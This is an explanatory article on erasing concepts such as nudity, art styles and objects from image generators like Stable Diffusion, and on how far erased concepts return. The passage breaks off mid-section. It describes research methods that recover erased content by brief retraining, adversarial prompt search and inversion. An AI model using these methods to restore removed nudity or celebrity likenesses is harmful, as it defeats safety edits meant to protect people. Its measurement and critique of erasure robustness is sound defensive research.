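# Recovery of erased concepts in generative models: why some return quickly and others slowly

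## What does it mean to erase a concept from an image generator?

Concept erasure changes a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, which may be an object such as a parachute, a style such as Van Gogh's, a named person, or a kind of content such as nudity. Many papers call it concept unlearning. Much of the early work, from 2023 on, concerns Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights anyone can download. Users can switch off a safety filter attached to such a model, so researchers turned to changing the weights.

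The erasure often does not last. A small amount of further training, known as relearning, brings some concepts back almost in full, while others barely return after the same training. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, call it short-term forgetting when a concept returns quickly and long-term forgetting when it returns slowly. Explaining the difference requires knowing what each erasure method did to the model, which in turn requires knowing how the model turns a sentence into a picture.

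### How the model makes a picture

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or a piece of one). The denoiser, a type of convolutional network called a U-Net, then removes noise from a compressed version of the image, called the latent. A decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

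The training task for the denoiser is simple to state. Take a captioned image, compress it, add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of a strength that the timestep $t$ sets, and adjust the weights $\theta$ until the network predicts that noise from the noisy latent $x_t$, the caption $c$ and the timestep:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

To generate, the sampler starts from pure noise, takes away part of the predicted noise, and repeats, often for 50 steps or so.

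This procedure teaches the network a distribution of images. The best possible noise prediction is, up to sign and scale, the gradient of $\log p(x_t\mid c)$, called the score, which points in the direction in which images with that caption become more probable. A network with a good estimate of the score at every noise level implicitly holds the distribution $p(x\mid c)$, since following the score from random noise through decreasing noise levels yields samples from it. The model's knowledge of parachutes is therefore its ability, given the word, to sample from the region of image space where parachute pictures lie. It has no separate entry for parachutes that somebody could delete. With an empty prompt, the same network samples from the unconditional distribution $p(x)$, which covers all the training images, so it should occasionally produce a parachute too.

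The prompt reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Two matrices turn each token vector $c_i$ into a key $k_i=W_kc_i$ and a value $v_i=W_vc_i$, and each patch of the half-finished image supplies a query $q$. Matching queries to keys gives an attention map, $\mathcal{A}\propto\mathrm{softmax}(qk^T)$, which shows how strongly each patch is tied to each token. The layer then adds the values to the image in those proportions. Many erasure methods target $W_k$ and $W_v$, small matrices that every prompt passes through.

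The prompt alone has a fairly weak effect on the image. Samplers therefore use classifier-free guidance, which runs the denoiser twice, with and without the prompt, and amplifies the difference between the two outputs.

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\alpha\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,],\qquad \alpha>1$$

The term in brackets is the change in the prediction due to the word "parachute". By Bayes' rule, it corresponds to the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x_t)$, the direction in which to change the image so that an imaginary classifier would assign "parachute" a higher probability. The guidance scale $\alpha$ is commonly 7.5.

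### The retrained reference

Ideally, a model with parachutes erased would behave like one trained from the start without any pictures of them, called the retrained reference. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, follow earlier unlearning research in treating this reference as the gold standard. They built a small-scale example by training a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 (tiny labelled photographs in ten classes) without the airplanes. When asked for an airplane, the model produced unrelated images, and it still produced good images of the other classes. Unlearning methods borrowed from image classification did worse on the same test, with some failing to remove the airplanes and others ruining the images of the remaining classes.

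Almost nobody can afford to train a full-scale image generator from scratch without the concept. The closest example is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on a dataset filtered for explicit images and took 150,000 GPU-hours. It is still a poor reference. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 test prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Filters miss some images, so a model trained on filtered data shows how a model without the concept would behave only to the extent that the filter worked.

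### Training away from a concept: ESD

The same paper introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that most later work either extends or compares itself with. It needs no images, only the name of the concept. The starting point is a wish about probabilities. If $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, the new model should make an image less likely the more the original would label it $c$:

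$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength. Take logarithms and gradients, and rewrite $P(c\mid x)$ by Bayes' rule as $P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. The term $P(c)$ does not depend on the image and drops out, which leaves $\nabla\log P(x)-\eta\,[\nabla\log P(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P(x)]$. Each gradient corresponds to a noise prediction. Write $\epsilon^*_c$ for the original model's prediction with the concept as prompt and $\epsilon^*_\varnothing$ for its prediction with an empty one, and the result is a training target for the denoiser:

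$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon^*_\varnothing-\eta\,(\epsilon^*_c-\epsilon^*_\varnothing)$$

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. To erase "parachute", each training step begins with the model being edited, which produces a half-denoised image from the prompt "parachute". A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the word and once with an empty prompt. Subtracting the empty-prompt prediction from the "parachute" prediction gives the parachute direction, and the target is the empty-prompt prediction minus that direction. The optimiser then moves the edited model's prediction for "parachute" towards the target. The original recipe repeats this step 1,000 times.

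Suppose, with invented numbers, that for one entry of the latent the frozen model predicts 0.20 without the word "parachute" and 0.50 with it. The word contributes 0.30, so with $\eta=1$ the target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model would have used 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45. The edited model, provided its empty-prompt prediction has not changed, uses 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.10 − 0.20) = −2.05. Guidance now moves the prediction away from parachutes by 2.25, the same amount by which it used to move it towards them.

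*EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes ESD as remapping the concept to a blank prompt. That description would be exact for $\eta=0$. With $\eta=1$, the target lies on the opposite side of the blank prompt from the parachute prompt. To match it, the edited model has to reproduce the parachute direction with its sign flipped, which, taken literally, requires the model to have that direction.

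Gandikota and colleagues tested the method by making ten models, each with one object class erased, and running a standard image classifier on 500 generated images per class. The classifier's accuracy on "parachute" fell from 98.0% to 23.8%, on "golf ball" from 97.4% to 5.8%, and on "church" only from 73.8% to 54.2%. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the nine other classes, so erasing one class also did considerable damage to the others. Some of the failures were partial, with parachutes losing their ribs and churches their crosses while the larger object stayed. A larger $\eta$ erases more but also does more damage. With nudity as the target, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of detections and reduced accuracy on objects by 7%, while $\eta=10$ removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%.

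ESD's training target doesn't specify which weights to fine-tune, so the method has two variants. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and has little effect on other painters' styles. ESD-u fine-tunes everything in the denoiser except cross-attention. It works whether or not the prompt names the concept, which suits objects and nudity, but when used to erase Van Gogh, it also removes his traits from other artists' styles. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) uses the label differently, describing ESD-u as fine-tuning all parameters. Comparing relearning speeds across papers therefore requires checking which weights were fine-tuned in each.

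### Other places to make the edit

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) separates methods that fine-tune the model from methods that solve for new weights directly. For studying relearning, it is more useful to group methods by which part of the model they change and what output the change is intended to produce.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only $W_k$ and $W_v$ and involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose a set $E$ of concepts to edit, each with a destination $c^*$, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. With $W_0$ for the original matrix and $W$ for the new one, they minimise

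$$\sum_{c\in E}\|Wc-W_0c^*\|^2+\sum_{c\in P}\|(W-W_0)\,c\|^2$$

The edit might map "Van Gogh" to "art", and it maps nudity to the empty prompt. Finding the best $W$ is an ordinary least squares problem, so a single matrix formula gives the answer in under a minute. After the edit, the denoiser treats the painter's name like the word "art", and the rest of the denoiser is unchanged. Image quality stayed close to the original model's with 100 artists erased but collapsed with 500.

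Forget-Me-Not (FMN) fine-tunes the same layers. It pushes the attention scores of the target concept's tokens towards zero, so that the prompt word doesn't affect any part of the image.

Several methods add parts instead of rewriting old ones, and most of these build on LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a correction to it:

$$W'=W+\beta BA$$

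$B$ is a tall, thin matrix, $A$ is a short, wide one, and $\beta$ scales their product. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, the adapter has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Researchers use LoRA both to erase concepts and to relearn them.

*One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SPM, which inserts adapters of rank one, the smallest possible, into the denoiser's layers. Each adapter changes a layer's output from $Wx$ to $Wx+(v_{reg}^Tx)\,v_{sig}$, where $v_{reg}$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the input and $v_{sig}$ is the signal that suppresses it. The training target is the same as ESD's, except that a surrogate concept replaces the empty prompt. An extra loss keeps the outputs for other concepts close to their original values, most strongly for concepts far from the target in meaning.

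*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) places a small network, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. Together, the erasers are 0.37% of the size of the U-Net. *Receler* keeps ESD's target but makes the training adversarial by alternating between two steps. The first searches for a sequence of artificial prompt vectors that makes the erased concept reappear, and the second trains the erasers to block it. *Receler* also penalises the erasers for changing parts of the image where the concept's tokens received little attention.

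*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to erase up to 100 concepts at once. In a text encoder, the vector for each token also carries information about its neighbours. When Lu, Wang and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore begins with a least-squares edit of $W_k$ and $W_v$, so that the words around "airplane" behave as they would around a generic word such as "sky". It then trains one LoRA adapter per concept on eight generated images, with a loss that reduces attention to the concept's tokens inside the object's outline. Training focuses on the later denoising steps, when a general outline becomes something specific. A second least-squares step combines all the adapters into a single set of weights.

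Other methods change weights across more of the network. SalUn uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for the target concept and changes only those, wherever they are. ScissorHands (SH) also selects weights by their sensitivity to the concept, and EraseDiff (ED) treats erasure as a bi-level problem, with one optimisation nested inside another.

AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. It builds on ESD's objective and, like Receler, trains against adversarial prompts. It also penalizes drift from the original model on a set of concepts to retain. In tests on various layers of both networks, the procedure was most robust when applied to the text encoder.

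### Measuring the collateral damage

Papers on erasure nearly always report two figures for how well the rest of the model survived. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector of features, and each set gets a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$. The distance is

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

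A lower value means the images are more alike, and the usual comparison is between generated images and real photographs for the same everyday captions. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks that map images and texts to vectors in a shared space, and the score is the similarity of the two vectors, often multiplied by 100. A higher score means a better match.

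Polowczyk and colleagues measured both for public versions of the methods above, each with nudity as the erased concept, on 10,000 everyday captions:

| Model | What the method changes | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (SD v1.4) | nothing | 17.0 | 31.1 |
| FMN | cross-attention | 16.8 | 30.8 |
| UCE | keys and values in cross-attention | 17.1 | 30.9 |
| SPM | added rank-one adapters | 17.5 | 31.0 |
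| ESD | cross-attention or the other layers | 18.1 | 30.2 |
| MACE | keys and values, with merged LoRA | 18.1 | 29.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 19.2 | 29.0 |
| SalUn | weights with large gradients | 33.5 | 28.7 |
| SH | weights sensitive to the concept | 129.3 | 23.7 |
| ED | bi-level fine-tuning | about 233 | 18.0 |

The last two models are badly broken. These figures do not measure whether the target concept is gone, since the captions do not mention it. They also cannot be compared between papers that use different captions and sample sizes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 14.5 in the ESD paper and 17.0 here.

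### Which methods researchers still test

The methods described here all predate 2025, and newer ones exist, but a few of the older ones remain the standard test cases. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) study the return of concepts erased with ESD-u, ESD-x, UCE and Receler from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes ESD-x and UCE among its baselines. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds a new method on UCE, and Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) build theirs on MACE in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*.

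Some newer image generators use a transformer as the denoiser, and many train by flow matching, where the network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards an image. ESD can be adapted to flow matching by replacing noise predictions with velocities, and both *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) use this version as a baseline. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline but excludes MACE for autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece and have no denoising schedule for MACE to use.

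The same method name can refer to different models in different papers, though. The original ESD trains for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, while the ESD-x in *Continual Concept Erasure* trains for 200 steps at 0.0001. When Aladawi and colleagues used UCE to erase the golf ball, it failed, and a classifier still found the ball in 80% of images before any relearning began. These differences could easily be mistaken for differences in how deeply a method erases.

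### Why silence is not absence

Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as a way to remove concepts permanently, safe even when users have the model's weights. Their evidence was the images the edited model generated when prompted. Such a test can show that prompting no longer produces the concept, but not that the concept is gone from the weights.

SPM is the clearest case. By design, it leaves the original weights unchanged, so deleting the adapter restores the old model exactly, including its ability to generate parachutes. A prompt test run with the adapter in place could still find no parachutes, so such a test can't show that the concept is absent from the underlying network.

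ESD does rewrite weights, but its loss is narrower than its derivation. The derivation lowers the probability of parachute images across the model's whole distribution, while the loss only constrains the prediction for the prompt "parachute". The loss doesn't require parachutes to become rarer under an empty prompt or under "a man floating down to a field", although changes to shared weights may make them rarer. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on much the same distinction. An erasure method may interfere with the guidance that leads the sampler to a concept, or it may reduce the concept's unconditional likelihood, possibly to zero. Text prompts alone are a weak way to distinguish these, so the paper also tests erased models by supplying visual context, altering the denoising trajectory, and steering with an outside classifier.

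Prompt tests can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a model can pass when erasure has removed too much. After the ED erasure in the table, the model produces hardly any nudity, but Polowczyk and colleagues report that it constantly generates a clothed person and has lost much of its ability to generate other classes.

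## What are short-term and long-term forgetting?

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguished short-term from long-term forgetting by putting models from ten erasure methods through the same short retraining procedure. Afterwards, some models drew the erased object in most of their images (short-term forgetting), while others almost never drew it (long-term forgetting).

Researchers already knew that erased concepts could return. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao et al. tried to prevent relearning, which they attribute partly to related concepts that remain after erasure, such as skin after nudity is erased. The newer study compares many erasure methods under the same treatment.

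### The borrowed vocabulary

The terms come from the psychology of memory, where short-term memory holds a phone number for seconds and long-term memory holds a childhood address for decades. Here, "short-term" describes the forgetting. Forgetting is short-term if a little training ends it, which means that the model's memory of the erased concept, such as parachutes, survived. The term refers to the amount of training rather than elapsed time, since an erased model never recovers by itself.

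The paper's use of "long-term memory" can be confusing. It describes nudity as "stored in long-term memory" in models where the erasure lasted, but it also states that ESD has not destroyed the long-term memory of Van Gogh's style, meaning that the erasure did not last.

Polowczyk and colleagues hypothesize that the two differ because short-term forgetting only hides the concept, while long-term forgetting substantially changes the distribution of images related to it. The measurement doesn't depend on whether this hypothesis is right.

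### How the relearning test works

The test procedure, MemoRa, starts from erased models that other groups had already published, and Polowczyk and colleagues have released code that downloads them. For each concept, the test uses six images, which it expands to 33 before any training. To expand them, it first converts each image back into the kind of noisy latent that a diffusion model starts from.

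That conversion is called DDIM inversion. Earlier diffusion samplers added a little fresh noise at every step, so the same starting noise could lead to different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced a sampler without the fresh noise, in which the starting latent fully determines the picture. Write the noisy latent as a mixture of the clean latent $x_0$ and noise:

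$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. Dividing by $\sqrt{a_t}$ gives $\bar x_t=x_0+s_t\epsilon$, where $s_t=\sqrt{(1-a_t)/a_t}$ is the ratio of noise to signal. In this notation, one step of the sampler is

$$\bar x_{t-1}=\bar x_t-(s_t-s_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$$

The step subtracts predicted noise in proportion to the drop in the noise ratio. Song and colleagues point out that this resembles Euler's method for solving a differential equation, and such an equation can run in either direction. Inversion runs it from the picture towards the noise:

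$$\bar x_t\approx\bar x_{t-1}+(s_t-s_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1},c,t-1)$$

Inversion is approximate because it uses the network's prediction at the point it has already reached. An exact reversal would need the prediction at $x_t$, but the step has not yet computed $x_t$.

In an invented example, one entry of $\bar x$ is 1.00 at a noise ratio of 0.5, and the network predicts noise of 0.40 there. Moving up to a ratio of 1.0 gives 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 1.20. On the way back, the network receives 1.20 and predicts 0.46, so the entry becomes 1.20 − 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.97. The 0.03 difference is reconstruction error, which can build up over the 50 steps.

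With two inverted images, the procedure can mix their latents and denoise the mixture into a new picture. Plain averaging would cause trouble. A Stable Diffusion latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries, and a random noise vector of that size nearly always has a length close to 128, the square root of 16,384. The average of two independent noise vectors has a length of only about 90, so the denoiser would receive less noise than it expects. Spherical interpolation moves along an arc between the two vectors instead of a straight line:

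$$z(\lambda)=\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,z_1+\frac{\sin(\lambda\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,z_2$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between them and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. If both vectors have length 128, so does every mixture. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) confirms that, in high dimensions, spherical interpolation keeps the distribution of the latents while linear interpolation shifts it.

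The erased model itself then turns the mixed latents into training images, hence the "self" in "self-regeneration". Denoising starts from an intermediate noise level, which leaves the model enough steps to add what it has retained but too few to move far from the source picture. A strongly erased model may still produce a reasonable picture with no parachute in it. It would then be trained on worse data than a weakly erased model, so the treatment is not quite the same for every method.

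Finally, a rank-4 LoRA adapter trains on the 33 images for 500 steps, one image at a time, which takes about 15 minutes. The adapter makes everyday images somewhat less realistic in most of the models, but averaging the noise predictions of the erased and relearned models reduces this effect.

### The Knowledge Recovery Score

Polowczyk and colleagues tested whether an erased object had returned by generating images from 50 prompts about it and checking the images with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and the test includes only those that the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 could illustrate correctly, so the original model scores 100%.

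The Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS) is the share of the lost performance that relearning restores. With $A_0$ for the detection rate of the original model, $A_u$ for the erased model and $A_r$ for the relearned one,

$$\text{KRS}=100\times\frac{A_r-A_u}{A_0-A_u}$$

A score of 0 means that relearning restored nothing, and 100 means that it restored everything. After SalUn erased the parachute, the classifier found it in 4 of 50 images (8%), and relearning raised this to 43 (86%). That is a gain of 78 percentage points out of a possible 92, so the KRS is 84.78. With AdvUnlearn, the count rose from 1 image (2%) to 3 (6%), a gain of 4 points out of a possible 98, so the KRS is 4.08.

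The same formula gives these scores for the other two objects in the study:

| Method | Church, before → after | KRS | Garbage truck, before → after | KRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 52% → 88% | 75.00 | 46% → 72% | 48.15 |
| SPM | 44% → 86% | 75.00 | 4% → 24% | 20.83 |
| ESD | 14% → 76% | 72.09 | 2% → 50% | 48.98 |
| SalUn | 10% → 66% | 62.22 | 2% → 52% | 51.02 |
| ED | 6% → 54% | 51.06 | 6% → 22% | 17.02 |
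| AdvUnlearn | 0% → 18% | 18.00 | 0% → 8% | 8.00 |
| SH | 0% → 2% | 2.00 | 0% → 0% | 0.00 |

The scores are given to two decimal places, but each is based on only 50 images, so one image changes a score by two percentage points. After relearning, SPM and ED differ by one garbage truck image. If the 50 images are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 16% for AdvUnlearn, which produced 3 parachutes, and 74% to 93% for SalUn, which produced 43. The gap between these two methods is far too large to be chance, but methods next to each other in the table could easily swap places in a second run.

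Because KRS is a ratio, it can also give the same score to a method that removed half of a concept and one that removed nearly all of it. FMN and ESD have similar scores for the church, but FMN left churches in 52% of images after erasure and ESD in 14%.

### One method, two kinds of forgetting

It is tempting to sort the methods into shallow and deep ones and leave it at that. SalUn and AdvUnlearn show why this doesn't work:

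| Erased concept | KRS with SalUn | KRS with AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7.86 | 18.36 |
| Parachute | 84.78 | 4.08 |
| Church | 62.22 | 18.00 |
| Garbage truck | 51.02 | 8.00 |

The labels "short-term" and "long-term" have to apply to a method and a concept together. SalUn's erasure is long-term for nudity but short-term for all three objects, so it would look like the more durable of the two methods if we tested only nudity, and much weaker if we tested only one of the objects.

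Even that is a simplification, because each cell in the table describes a particular trained model. The SalUn model with nudity erased has an FID of 33.5 on everyday captions, while the one with churches erased has 17.4, almost the same as the original model. Training changed the first model far more, and that may matter as much as which concept was erased.

The labels for some other methods also change with the erased object. Polowczyk and colleagues list SPM and ED among the methods with high recovery for the parachute, along with FMN, ESD and SalUn, but count both as long-term for the garbage truck, along with AdvUnlearn and SH. The long-term label is especially odd for SPM, which by design only adds small adapters to the original weights. All three objects recovered slowly after erasure with AdvUnlearn or SH. In a smaller demonstration with MACE, the likenesses of two erased celebrities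 came back after the researchers trained one adapter per person and combined the adapters.

For nudity, the paper calls the erasure by SPM and ESD shallow and treats SalUn, ED and SH as long-term cases. UCE is in neither group, although its KRS of 18.92 is almost the same as AdvUnlearn's 18.36. The definitions distinguish quick from difficult recovery but give no numerical threshold between them. If SPM's 20.83 for the garbage truck counts as long-term, then UCE's result for nudity should as well.

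Calling FMN's result short-term forgetting would be misleading because the method hardly erased the concept. Before any relearning, the detector still flagged 88.03% of its images for nudity. That left only about 12 percentage points for relearning to restore, and a gain of 6 would already give a KRS of 50.

The nudity scores also come from a looser test than the object scores. The detector counts an image if it finds at least one exposed body part at a low confidence threshold, and its list of body parts includes feet, bellies and armpits. Polowczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a single detected feature is a poor measure of the whole concept. A KRS of 18 for nudity therefore does not indicate the same amount of recovery as a KRS of 18 for the church.

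### Van Gogh, where the score and the eye disagree

The results for Van Gogh's style fit the scheme badly. Relearning raised the detection rate from 16% to 28% for ESD, from 32% to 52% for FMN and from 64% to 68% for SPM, which gives KRS values of 14.29, 29.41 and 11.11. It did not change the rate for UCE (78%), AdvUnlearn (6%) or Ablating Concepts (52%), an erasure method tested here only on styles. Nearly all of these results look like long-term forgetting, even though several of the models had not forgotten much to begin with.

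Polowczyk and colleagues conclude the opposite, arguing that the relearned images clearly show Van Gogh's strong brushstrokes and swirling skies, and that the classifier fails to recognise them because they are so intense. Because the classifier, a vision transformer fine-tuned on a collection of paintings, was uncertain, they counted an image as a success if Van Gogh was among its top three predictions.

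They may well be right about the pictures, but if the classifier misses obvious Van Goghs after relearning, it may also have missed some before. In that case, the erased models retained more of the style than their scores suggest. A later test supports their reading for only some methods. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) found that, with 2,000 training pairs, the style returned quickly after erasure by ESD, SPM and UCE but slowly after AdvUnlearn.

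### Relearning compared with adversarial prompts

The study also ran UnlearnDiffAtk, an existing test that leaves the weights alone and searches for a wording of the prompt that brings the concept back. Running both tests on the same models shows whether a concept that resists training also resists clever prompting. The figures are the percentages of images in which the classifier found the object:

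| Model and object | Plain prompt | Prompt search | Relearning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED, church | 6 | 52 | 54 | 100 |
| AdvUnlearn, church | 0 | 8 | 18 | 50 |
| SH, church | 0 | 4 | 2 | 34 |
| SPM, garbage truck | 4 | 82 | 24 | 92 |
| ED, garbage truck | 6 | 40 | 22 | 86 |
| AdvUnlearn, garbage truck | 0 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| SH, garbage truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The garbage truck concept erased with SPM fits the scheme least well. It is classed as long-term forgetting because relearning brought back only a quarter of the trucks. But rewording the prompt brought back 82% without any training, so the model could still draw them. A low KRS shows that a concept resists this particular retraining, but the concept may still be easy to recover in another way.

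AdvUnlearn and SH resist recovery better under both tests, but the combination still produced a church in half of AdvUnlearn's images and a third of SH's. Only SH with the garbage truck showed no recovery at all. That model is badly damaged in general, with an FID of 71 on everyday captions compared with 17 for the original, so its failure to draw a garbage truck is weak evidence that it forgot garbage trucks in particular.

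The prompt search takes between 5 and 19 minutes per prompt, while the relearned model makes an image in about six seconds. The search also tends to change the picture. Polowczyk and colleagues compared images from the nudity prompts with those of the original model, using the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings, where 1 is a perfect match. For ESD, the relearned model scored 0.78 and the prompt search 0.74. For AdvUnlearn, the scores were 0.66 and 0.59. Relearning thus brings the model closer to its old behaviour than the prompt search does, even when the prompt search triggers the detector more often.

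### Can inversion tell the two kinds apart?

KRS is one criterion for deciding which kind of forgetting a model shows, and a second uses only the inversion step. For example, the second test inverts a picture of a parachute into noise and has the erased model denoise it. The forgetting counts as short-term if the parachute comes back and long-term if the model produces something else. This test is attractive because it requires no training, but neither outcome is easy to interpret.

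The inversion itself may cause a reconstruction to fail. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the approximation in DDIM inversion often accumulates considerable error when the sampler uses strong classifier-free guidance. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports that guidance amplifies reconstruction errors until the latent leaves its original path. This happens even in models with nothing erased. In a model edited with ESD, guidance for the word "parachute" also pushes the image away from parachutes. That alone could make the reconstruction fail, even if the model would still generate a parachute under an empty prompt.

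A successful round trip is not conclusive either. If the steps are small enough, and the same network runs in both directions with the same prompt and guidance, the return trip retraces the outward path and recovers the original picture. This happens whatever the network predicts, as long as its predictions vary smoothly, so even a network with random weights would pass. The latent at the end of the outward path should reflect what the model has learned. A model that treats parachute pictures as plausible should map them to latents that look like ordinary random noise, because it starts from such noise when it generates images.

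Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, therefore measured both how closely the erased model reproduced the picture and how likely the recovered latent was as a random starting point. They tested nine erasure methods on up to six concepts each, including the parachute, the church and Van Gogh's style. They measured closeness with PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error in which a higher value means a closer match. The average PSNR was at least 25 decibels for every method and concept. A PSNR of 25 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 14 brightness levels out of 255.

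To measure likelihood, Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted pictures of the erased concept and a reference set of everyday photographs, then compared how far each set's latents were from true random noise. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as likely to generate the erased concept as the everyday photographs, and successful erasure should give a much higher number. The highest ratio was 2.49, and many erased models scored about the same as the original model. The researchers conclude that the models retain the erased concepts.

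Their likelihood measure is a weak test of whether a latent $z$ is random noise. The negative log-likelihood of $z$ under standard Gaussian noise is $\tfrac12\|z\|^2$ plus a constant, so it depends only on the length of the vector. A latent with the faint outline of a parachute in it could have the same length as typical noise and pass the test, although a sampler would practically never draw it. This is a realistic worry because, according to the survey of image editing, DDIM inversion produces noise maps without the statistics of pure Gaussian noise.

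Taken at face value, though, these results don't agree with KRS. All nine methods pass the inversion test, so all would count as short-term, including AdvUnlearn, which has a KRS of 4.08 for the parachute, and SH, which scored 0 for the garbage truck. The rankings don't match either. ESD has the highest ratio, 2.49 for the parachute, yet it is one of the methods from which Polowczyk and colleagues easily recovered that concept.

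The disagreement may come partly from the inversion tools. Rusanovsky and colleagues used Renoise, which refines each inversion step several times and might succeed on some models where plain DDIM inversion fails. If so, the same erased model could be labeled short-term with one tool and long-term with the other, because the criterion would depend on the quality of the inversion.

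## Does slow recovery show that the concept is gone?

AdvUnlearn has some of the lowest Knowledge Recovery Scores (KRS) in the MemoRa tests, but the score only measures how a model responded to one retraining procedure. A low score might mean that the method removed the concept instead of hiding it, but it might also mean that the retraining was too short or changed the wrong weights, or that the erasure left something that hinders relearning.

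### One score is a point on a curve

"Quick" and "slow" describe rates, while KRS is a single measurement at a fixed training budget. Two invented models show why this matters. Suppose that the percentage of lost performance that training restores follows the curve

$$R(t)=C\,(1-e^{-t/\tau})$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps, $C$ is the ceiling that recovery approaches, and $\tau$ sets how soon it gets there. Model A has a ceiling of 40 and a $\tau$ of 50 steps. Model B has a ceiling of 90 and a $\tau$ of 500 steps.

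| Training steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 9 |
| 100 | 35 | 16 |
| 300 | 40 | 41 |
| 500 | 40 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 78 |

At 100 steps, model A looks like a case of short-term forgetting and model B like a case of long-term forgetting. But by 1,000 steps, B has recovered almost twice as much as A. Model A approaches its maximum recovery sooner but never regains half of what it lost, while B regains half after about 405 steps. A score taken after a single number of steps therefore can't separate how fast recovery starts from how far it goes.

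Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, measured recovery in Stable Diffusion 1.4 after nudity had been erased with ESD. The detection rate rose from 0.7% in the erased model to 11.9% after 125 training steps, 21.8% after 250, 27.0% after 375 and 33.0% after 500. The unerased original scored 52.3%, so the KRS formula gives about 22, 41, 51 and 63 for the four measurements after training began. The same model could therefore appear to recover slowly or fairly quickly depending on when training stopped, and recovery was still rising at the last measurement.

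Recovery may not be steady. On FLUX, a newer generator that uses a transformer as its denoiser, the detection rates at 50, 100, 150 and 200 steps were 21.4%, 17.9%, 22.1% and 38.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the dip at 100 steps may be noise, but a study that ended at 150 steps would have missed the jump to 38.3%.

### The test may train the wrong weights

The most direct evidence on AdvUnlearn comes from the Van Gogh experiment in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. The researchers took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which six methods had erased Van Gogh's style. One of these, their own CeFlune, edits only the linear layers that respond differently to the concept's name and to an empty prompt. Another, ConceptPrune, zeroes the weights that matter most for the concept.

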